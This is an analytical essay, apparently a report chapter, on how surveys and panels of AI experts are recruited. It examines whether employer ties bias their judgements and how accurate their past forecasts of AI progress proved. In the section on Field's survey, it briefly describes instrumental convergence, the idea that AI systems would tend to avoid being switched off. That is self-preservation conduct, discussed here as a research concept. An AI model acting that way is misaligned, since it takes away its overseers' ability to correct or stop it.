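Even the 38% is a rough figure. The contact at OpenAI posted the invitation in a chat channel with 85 members and told them to reply only if they fitted the description, so the organiser had to rely on a guess of how many did. No respondent named DeepMind as an employer, although he had approached it. MIRI's staff were about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named their employer. The difference is small and is based on five people, but 17 of the 44 respondents didn't name an employer.

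Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent out the other survey in August 2020 and published the results in June 2021. They wrote to a somewhat longer list of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied, a little over half. A commenter on the May survey noticed that the August 2020 survey and two earlier anonymous ones had all produced notably lower estimates than the May one for roughly similar questions. He found this puzzling because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations.

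The questions differed, so who replied may not explain the whole gap. Several respondents complained that a future "drastically" worse than it could have been includes some pleasant futures that fall far short of the ideal. With 44 replies, chance could also account for much of the gap. Still, the two surveys show that "AI safety researchers" don't have one known opinion that any survey will find. Any figure quoted for the group depends on who was on the contact list and which half or so of them replied.

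Wording and membership also explain the gap between these specialists and the authors surveyed by AI Impacts, whose median was 5%, but membership probably matters more here. People seldom make a career of preventing a disaster they consider nearly impossible. The specialists' estimates may still be better than other people's, because they have thought about the question for longer. But the number of specialists who are worried isn't evidence of that, since worry is part of why they became specialists.

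### When the organiser picks every reviewer

The AI Safety Index has no nonresponse problem in the usual sense, because the Future of Life Institute picks its reviewers by hand. The institute is the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Its index grades the safety practices of leading AI companies. Staff gather evidence on each company, a few invited experts give letter grades, and the institute averages them. Seven reviewers graded the first edition, in December 2024. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have both warned publicly that advanced AI could end in catastrophe.

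With so few reviewers, each invitation can noticeably move the average. In the usual American system, a C is worth 2.0 points and a B is worth 3.0. Suppose five of seven reviewers give a company a C and two give it a B. The average is 2.29, which rounds to a C+. If the institute had replaced two of the reviewers who gave a C with two equally qualified but more lenient ones who gave a B, the average would have been 2.57, which rounds to a B−. Replacing two respondents in a survey of 2,778 people would not visibly change the results.

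The institute has publicly argued that companies are moving too fast, and this intellectual commitment could influence its choice of reviewers even if it acts in good faith. An organiser looking for reviewers who take AI safety seriously will think first of people who have said they worry about it. An industry association compiling the same index from the same evidence would probably invite different reviewers, who would probably give higher grades.

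The makeup of the panel affects the companies' grades more than their ranking. Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one lowers every company's average, but if the two agree on which company is the most careful, that company stays on top. The ranking can also change when reviewers disagree about what safety means. A reviewer who cares most about plans for controlling superhuman systems could rank the same companies differently from one who cares most about discrimination and privacy.

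## Whether an expert's employer predicts their judgement of AI

Organisers who want a balanced panel often start by balancing where its members work, because employers are easier to look up than opinions. This helps only if people at AI companies judge AI differently from people elsewhere. Such a difference wouldn't necessarily mean that either group is biased.

### Four explanations for a gap

Employees of an AI company might expect faster progress than professors do because their shares gain value if the company's products seem powerful, which may bias their judgement. Selection could produce the same gap, since people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to a company that promises it. Employees also use new models before outsiders can, which gives them information that outsiders lack. Finally, out of loyalty, they may say in public what suits the company, whatever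 they privately think.

Affiliation bias is a shift in a person's judgement caused by their employer, funder or community. Incentive and loyalty fit this definition, although loyalty may change only what the person says. Selection doesn't fit, because people held their views before they joined the company. Information does change people's judgement, but it isn't a bias, because the same evidence could also persuade an outsider.

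The explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone changes jobs.

| Explanation | After joining an AI company | After leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Views drift towards whatever benefits the company | Views drift back, but only once the person has sold the shares |
| Selection | No change | No change, unless a change of mind was the reason for leaving |
| Information | Views change as the person sees unreleased systems | Views persist, and outsiders catch up as the systems become public |
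| Loyalty in public speech | Public statements change, anonymous answers don't | Public statements change back, unless the person has agreed not to criticise the company |

The main studies compare groups at a single moment and don't follow people from one job to the next, so any of the four explanations can produce the same gap.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. It asks the panel five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three waves of questions. In total, 339 experts answered these at least in part: 119 AI policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 experts from the AI industry and 68 economists.

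The design should weaken some kinds of affiliation bias. The report quotes members without naming them, so they can't please an employer by sounding loyal. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that reward them for stating their real beliefs. But prizes can do little to encourage honest forecasts about 2040, and $2,000 is small compared with the value of a frontier lab employee's shares.

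Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. They called this "similar to what you would expect from chance" and concluded that the groups largely predict the same future.

That reading is a little too relaxed. Chance alone would produce about 0.05 × 408 = 20 significant results. If the comparisons were independent, the number would vary around 20 with a standard deviation of

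$$\sqrt{408 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 4.4$$

and 32 would be 2.6 standard deviations too high. That happens by luck roughly once in a hundred times, so the groups would seem to differ on something.

However, the comparisons aren't independent. Four groups make six pairs, so the 408 comparisons cover 68 forecasts, but the three waves of five or six questions had at most 18 questions in total. A typical question must therefore have supplied several forecasts, such as the same quantity in different years. A member who expects many driverless taxis in 2027 will expect many in 2030 too. The pairs also overlap, so if the panel's economists happen to be cautious, they will differ from three other groups at once.

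This overlap doesn't change the expected number of significant results, but it makes a number far from 20 more likely. If the comparisons came in blocks of four that always agreed, the standard deviation would double to 8.8, and 32 would not be unusual. The amount of overlap is unknown, so no simple test applies. A better test would shuffle the group labels among the members, keeping each member's answers together, and recount the significant comparisons. Repeating this thousands of times would show how often 32 or more occur by chance.

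Comparisons of small groups can also miss real differences, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. With 76 people in one group and 68 in the other, a true gap of a quarter of a standard deviation would go undetected about two times in three. Any gap is probably modest, though. The same panel's 60 superforecasters differed significantly from the experts on about 30% of forecasts, and comparing the 119 policy experts with the 76 industry members has almost as much statistical power. If policy experts and industry members differed as much as experts and superforecasters do, the results should have shown it.

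### How few of them work at frontier companies

The result is much weaker evidence about staff at frontier AI companies. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other prominent AI companies or had contributed to leading models, and the rest came from lists of computer scientists, referrals and other sources. If the 20 frontier-company staff had rated an event 20 percentage points more likely than everyone else did, the industry group's mean would have risen by only about five points.

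Industry was also the hardest group to recruit. Of the 1,640 people on the industry list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 11% of those on the policy list. Employees of leading AI labs were 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered the first wave. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees extra weight in the headline figures, but not in the tests that compared groups. Weighting also can't show how the lab employees who didn't reply would have answered.

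The heads of the companies publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel thought too soon. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030.

All four explanations apply especially strongly to chief executives. They tend to own a lot of shares, they have staked their careers on the technology, they can see new systems first, and speaking for the company is part of their job. The gap between them and the panel therefore can't show which explanation is right. Nor does it show that they exaggerated, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged their forecasts only slightly too optimistic and the experts' too slow. Comparing the chief executives'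 answers with anonymous answers from their own employees would be more informative. The panel has about 20 such employees, but Murphy and colleagues don't report their answers separately.

### Later forecasts

Summaries of later waves treat the experts as one group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the wave of late 2025, compares them mainly with superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds the public, as does the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the wave of May and June 2026. In that wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Company staff have a stake in whether this happens, so it would be useful to know whether their forecasts differed from those of other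 experts.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by an overlapping team, addresses the question more directly. It compared the forecasts of staff at organisations that build frontier models with those of academic economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Differences between groups were small compared with the disagreements within them.

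This is better evidence about frontier staff, but there can't have been many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, gives a combined total of 52 industry and policy experts. Insiders also have little advantage on this subject. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Early access to a model might help someone predict its abilities, but it wouldn't help much in predicting how quickly hospitals and law firms will use it. So company staff could agree with economists about growth and still disagree about what the next model will be able to do.

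### Interviews on both sides

Interviews from August and September 2025 give a very different impression. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether AI would automate AI research, and whether that could start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors until the process needs no human help. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were at universities, and five were elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

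The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. The academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas to overcome, and more of them doubted that growth would be explosive. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and objected to the "all or nothing" way people talk about it. Overall, 20 of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

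Participants explained the divide in different ways. A former frontier researcher pointed to information, having watched from the inside as successive arguments against rapid progress turned out to be false. Some company researchers pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. More sceptical participants pointed to incentives, because the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. People seem to have favoured the explanation most flattering to their own side, which is a reason not to settle the matter by counting how often each one came up.

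Some participants described pressure on academics as well. A professor said that scepticism was part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A doctoral student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If they are right, part of the gap between professors and company staff comes from affiliation bias at the universities. An organiser who treats professors as neutral would attribute the whole gap to bias among company staff.

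The four former employees are the closest these studies come to evidence on whether changing jobs changes an expert's views. If incentives caused the gap, people who had left and sold their shares should hold views closer to the academics', whereas if information or selection caused it, they should still agree with their old colleagues. The four had mixed views on the path to automation, and they are too few to settle the question, especially since some may have left because they disagreed with the company.

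The other groups are small too. If, hypothetically, six of the seven company researchers but only three of the nine academics had seen a clear path, chance alone would produce a split that wide about 6% of the time. Recruitment may also have widened the gap. Ten participants came through recommendations or contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Field and colleagues sought out contrarians. If they found most of their believers at companies and most of their contrarians at universities, the gap would partly reflect how they recruited. The interviews are more useful for understanding people's reasons than for measuring the gap.

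### Company researchers in general

By contrast, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, has thousands of respondents but no separate results for frontier companies. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 people with AI papers on a preprint site that company researchers also use. About 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. Of these, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector.

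The first three rows of the table come from an open question about the one thing that most worried people about AI.

| Answer | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 4% | 7% |
| Most worried about jobs | 7% | 9% |
| Most worried about the environment | 2% | 0% |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% | 43% |

The question about training data is the best test of the incentive explanation, because getting permission from every writer and artist would cost AI companies a lot. Company researchers were only four points less likely to demand this permission, and O'Donovan and colleagues didn't consider the difference significant.

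Company researchers were more worried than academics that people exaggerate the technology, which goes against the idea that company staff talk it up. They may see more of the gap between the advertising and the product. Their answers about the environment do suit the companies' interests, and so does their being more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. With about 50 categories of worry to compare, two or three differences would look significant by chance, but those on hype and the environment are far too strong for that (p = 0.00002 for each).

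Researchers' expectations about AI predicted worry about hype better than their type of employer did. Among people who didn't think artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it was. That eight-point gap is much larger than the three-point gap between researchers at companies and those at universities.

This fits with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which industry researchers and academics gave the same median estimate of extinction risk. "Industry" in such surveys covers everyone from frontier developers to firms that use AI to sort parcels. The label is too broad to predict much, so balancing a panel by sector alone would probably change the result very little.

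### Communities matter more than sectors

The community a researcher belongs to may matter more. The interview study's lead author had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts about why they disagree over catastrophic risk (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the average ratings for five.

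| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

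Across all nine statements, academics and industry staff differed by an average of 0.2 points, while academics and safety researchers differed by almost one point. Academics and industry staff differed most on whether safety work wastes time. Industry staff disagreed more strongly that it does, which again is not what we would expect from commercial incentives alone.

The groups are tiny, probably about seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, because every average for the first group is a multiple of one seventh and every average for the second is a multiple of one fourteenth. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. The differences between academia and industry could easily be due to chance. Some of the differences between safety researchers and everyone else are too large to be due to chance, but they may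 reflect the views of that fellowship more than those of the field.

Field suspects that a lack of information explains much of the scepticism. Only 21% of the experts knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

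The survey included a small experiment on this point. Participants each read one of four randomly chosen passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. A few minutes of reading provides much less information than a year of working on safety, so the experiment doesn't rule out the information explanation. It does suggest that reading one good article isn't enough to change sceptics' minds.

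### Studies that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to track whether people's judgements of AI change when they change jobs. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already surveys the same people repeatedly and records their employers when they join, so it would only need to keep asking where they work. In spring 2026, it compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they had given nine months earlier.

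A professor might give some capability a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, join a frontier company, and say 35% a year later. If similar professors who stayed at their universities went from 20% to 25% over the same year, the move might explain the other ten points of the rise. The organisers would also want several forecasts from before the move, because someone who is already becoming more optimistic may change jobs for that reason, which would be a selection effect.

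An expert's ratings could change after joining an AI company because of financial incentives or inside information. One way to separate the two is to compare employees' and outsiders' ratings before and after the company releases a model its staff have been using. The gap should shrink after the release if it came from inside information, but not if it came from owning shares. Former employees who keep their shares offer a second comparison, because they still have the incentive but no longer get new inside information.

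Few members of a panel this size will change employers in any one year, and fewer will move to or from a frontier company. Doctoral students would be a better group to follow, because nearly all of them change employers when they graduate. Researchers could survey them a year before they look for jobs and again two years after they start work. If the students who later joined frontier companies already expected faster progress than their classmates did, selection would explain at least that part of the later gap.

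To test whether loyalty to an employer affects what experts say publicly about AI, researchers could run an experiment at one company. They could tell a random half of the staff that their answers will appear under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much people adjust what they say for an audience.

Some employees won't believe a promise of confidentiality, particularly if the survey comes through their manager. A list experiment lets them answer without having to trust it. Half the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a sensitive fifth, such as "my company understates the risks of its models". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the fifth statement, and nobody has revealed their own answer to it. With 200 people in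 each half, the margin of error could be 20 percentage points either way, so the method would suit only a large company.

A study could test the information explanation by giving outside experts the same access to unreleased models that staff have. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could record their forecasts before and after they get access, but they are few and the companies chose them. A better design would recruit volunteers from among outside experts and choose by lottery who sees the unreleased model. If the winners moved towards the staff's estimates and the losers didn't, access would be the likely reason. The winners should answer anonymously, because those who hope to be invited back may become loyal to the company.

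## Whether those closest to the technology judge it better

Early access to a model may change an expert's estimates without making them more accurate. People who want to keep conflicted experts on panels assume that closeness to the technology does improve accuracy. They argue that most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them, so a panel that excludes everyone with a stake will know less and make larger errors. If the extra errors outweigh the bias removed, the exclusion makes the panel less accurate, even though it looks fairer.

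A panel can lose a lot of knowledge when it excludes insiders, as the drug advisory committees did after Congress effectively excluded members with financial ties. Whether excluding them is worthwhile depends on how biased the insiders are and how much less the outsiders know.

### Bias and noise

The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Let $X$ be the estimate of an expert drawn at random from some group, $\mu$ the group's average estimate and $\theta$ the true value. Then

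$$E[(X-\theta)^2] = (\mu-\theta)^2 + E[(X-\mu)^2]$$

The first term on the right is the square of the group's bias. The second is the group's variance, or squared standard deviation, which measures how much members scatter around their own average. The formula follows from writing $X-\theta$ as $(X-\mu)+(\mu-\theta)$, squaring it and taking the average. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero.

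Suppose a panel has to estimate the percentage of tasks in a programming test that a new model will complete. Company insiders overestimate by 8 percentage points on average, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. Outsiders have no bias, but they know the model only from press reports, so their estimates have a standard deviation of 20. The mean squared error is 8² + 10² = 164 for one insider's estimate and 20² = 400 for one outsider's. A single insider is therefore a better choice than a single outsider, despite the bias.

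A panel's average behaves differently. If members' errors are independent, averaging $n$ estimates divides the variance by $n$ but leaves the bias alone.

| Panel size | Insiders only (64 + 100/n) | Outsiders only (400/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 400 |
| 4 | 89 | 100 |
| 5 | 84 | 80 |
| 10 | 74 | 40 |
| 100 | 65 | 4 |

In panels of five or more, the outsiders' average is more accurate than the insiders'. Averaging a hundred insiders is hardly more accurate than averaging ten, because nearly all the error that remains is the bias they share.

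This still doesn't justify excluding every insider. If two members of a ten-person panel are insiders, the average has a bias of only 1.6 points and a mean squared error of about 37, slightly lower than the 40 for ten outsiders. A panel of two insiders and two outsiders has a mean squared error of 78.5, which is lower than that of four insiders or four outsiders.

The outsiders' advantage also depends on their making different mistakes. If they all read the same press reports and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the mean squared error of their average can't fall below 80, however many the organiser recruits. In this example, a correlation of 0.16 is enough to make the insiders' average more accurate at every panel size.

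These figures are invented, and an organiser rarely knows the real ones. Measuring them requires a setting where experts judge work both close to their own and far from it, and where the quality of that work later becomes clear.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's field

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, awards most of its grants on the advice of committees of working scientists, who often judge proposals in their own specialty. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li used these committees to measure how much better informed reviewers are about work close to their own, and how much they favour it. She concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

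Li's method relies on expertise and bias affecting applications differently. A reviewer who favours their own field raises the chances of every application in it, while one who understands the field better raises the chances of the good applications and lowers the chances of the bad ones. She therefore needed to know which reviewers were close to which applicants, and how good each application was.

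1. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.
2. She measured an application's quality by the later citations to papers on the proposed research. She could do this even for rejected applications, because applicants often propose work that they have nearly finished. She left out papers that appeared late enough for the grant money to have affected them.
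3. Scientists whom reviewers cite are probably better than average, so she compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of committee members had cited. Some of these applicants had more of their citations from permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

The comparison works only if those applicants are otherwise similar, and the appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that their quality was about the same.

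The draft version, Li (2013), covers almost 100,000 applications. It found that each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as making the proposal a quarter of a standard deviation better. But committees were also better at identifying strong applications when a permanent member was close to the applicant, by over 50% on Li's measure. Treating those applicants as if nobody on the committee knew their field would have removed both effects and lowered the quality of the funded research by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a similar figure, about 3%, for the published version.

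The reviewers' knowledge did slightly more good than their favouritism did harm. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because a reviewer who can predict what their own circle will cite looks like a good judge whether or not the work deserves the citations. The calculation also leaves out people who never apply. Li told the association that a field that looks like a club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions.

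Experts don't always favour work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers judged proposals more harshly the closer they were to the applicant's field. Specialists may notice more faults, or they may see the applicant as a competitor.

Li's reviewers had an intellectual commitment to their field rather than a financial stake in it, which limits what her result implies about company staff. An NIH committee also includes people from several specialties who each favour their own, so their biases partly offset one another. Employees of AI companies may all lean the same way on a question such as whether regulation is necessary. In Li's model of how reviewers advise a committee, the committee does well to follow a conflicted expert's advice only up to a certain level of bias. Above that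 level, the expert would recommend almost anything in their field, so the committee learns nothing from the recommendation.

### Forecasts from 2022

Forecasts about AI from 2022 are now old enough to check in a similar way. From June to October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people considered threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in one of these subjects and the rest were superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups did not converge on the largest risks, but the organisers could score their forecasts.

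By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own subject were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse.

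Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
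| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One way to compare the groups is to divide the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' and multiply the four ratios. This favours the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but it treats the outcomes as independent, when the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1, which is only modest evidence that specialists understood AI better.

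The climate results are another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. If experts tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, their better record on AI may be due as much to a lucky bias as to knowledge.

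Taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups. For these questions, then, using a panel mattered more than whether its members were specialists or superforecasters. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or events that rarely happen. The no-change rule, however, would have missed all four of the AI outcomes.

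### People who expected rapid progress

The tournament's AI experts weren't all convinced that powerful AI was near. The AI Digest, a publication that tracks AI progress, surveyed a group that leaned much more towards that view. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people who forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

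| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

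These forecasters, who are immersed in AI, predicted benchmark scores well, with Cybench the main exception, but were less accurate about how AI would affect the world. They misjudged how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risks to "high", which OpenAI did.

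Within the survey group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than the others on some benchmarks, but the two camps were about equally accurate overall. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A panel drawn from only one camp would probably have been about as accurate for 2025, although its view of 2030 would have been very different.

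### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel so far

Most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, so there are only a few early results, not yet enough for a proper ranking of its groups. These results mostly show that the panel underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

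The forecast was off by five years, but the error looks smaller when counted in problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in the set, when the experts had expected about two. A commenter on the Institute's post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

A forecast from spring 2026 became outdated almost as quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, in hours of skilled human work. The best figure at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.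 The result is little evidence of who judges better, since all three groups gave nearly the same answer.

In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, but they now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. Their median year for an eight-hour time horizon is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts did. This may be only because their estimates started lower. But if their earlier dates prove right, their willingness to revise will have made up for knowing less about the technology.

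Superforecasters also expect AI to beat their own results on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median forecast. The company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to describing them as "bullish". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them thought the benchmark's design favoured machines because it had many data-heavy questions and a fixed human baseline from 2024. The company has an interest in this reading, but the forecasters' written reasons support it.

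### The Millennium Prize forecast

Murphy and colleagues asked the panel how likely AI was to solve an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem, or to assist substantially in solving one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it below 30% and another quarter above 81%.

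AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within about a year of the forecast's publication. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents had worked on it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

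The proof fits any ordinary meaning of "substantially assist". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The event happening in 2026 is consistent with a 60% forecast that it would happen by 2040. The forecasts for 2030 are more revealing, with a median of 20.4% from experts and 20.5% from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Knowing more about AI apparently made no difference, and both groups seem to have expected much slower progress.

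Under the question's rules, however, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The question therefore can't resolve before late 2028. The prize for the one earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, was announced seven years after publication, and a similar delay would push recognition of the new solutions past 2030. The median doesn't show whether forecasters who said 20% thought the mathematics was too hard for AI, which was mistaken, or expected mathematical institutions to move slowly, which could still turn out to be right.

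Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the Institute's interview, gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median. The biggest influence on him was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and an insider with a large stake. In early 2025 Hassabis had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and press reports later suggested Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. The prediction was nearly right about the date, although a competitor reached a solution first. Hassabis knew what his researchers were working on, and a panel that ignored him because of his position would have missed the best clue available. But company leaders make many bold predictions, and it is easy to pick out the successful one afterwards.

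### Why a good record says little about catastrophe

The tournament offers no evidence that the more accurate forecasters also judge the risk of disaster better. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter were about as worried as the least accurate, so weighting experts by their record wouldn't have changed the group's risk estimates much.

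Short-term questions also test a different skill from estimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Benchmark scores arrive every few weeks and usually follow a trend, which a forecaster can extend. A forecaster estimating the risk of catastrophe has no such trend and must judge how advanced systems will behave, what people will do with them and whether governments will react in time.

In a small pilot study, two groups of forecasters nearly agreed about the pace of AI progress under a shared assumption but still disagreed widely about its effects. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects,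 the medians became 20.5% and 18%. They then estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming much faster AI progress raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The exact figures are unreliable with so few participants, but such a wide gap is hard to attribute to chance.

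Waiting to see who is right won't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster an 18% chance and another gives it 0.5%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second by only 1.2 to 1, because the first had given that outcome 82% and the second 99.5%. It would take sixteen independent disasters, each with the same two forecasts and none occurring, to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour the first by 36 to 1, but by then it would be too late for the panel's advice to help.

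Checking short-term predictions can still expose a bad argument for a risk estimate. If someone put the risk of catastrophe in the 2030s near zero because they thought AI was decades away from serious mathematics, that reason no longer holds. But no benchmark tests the belief that people would notice the danger and stop it, so an estimate based on that belief is unaffected.

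## Anchoring on question wording and on numbers already seen

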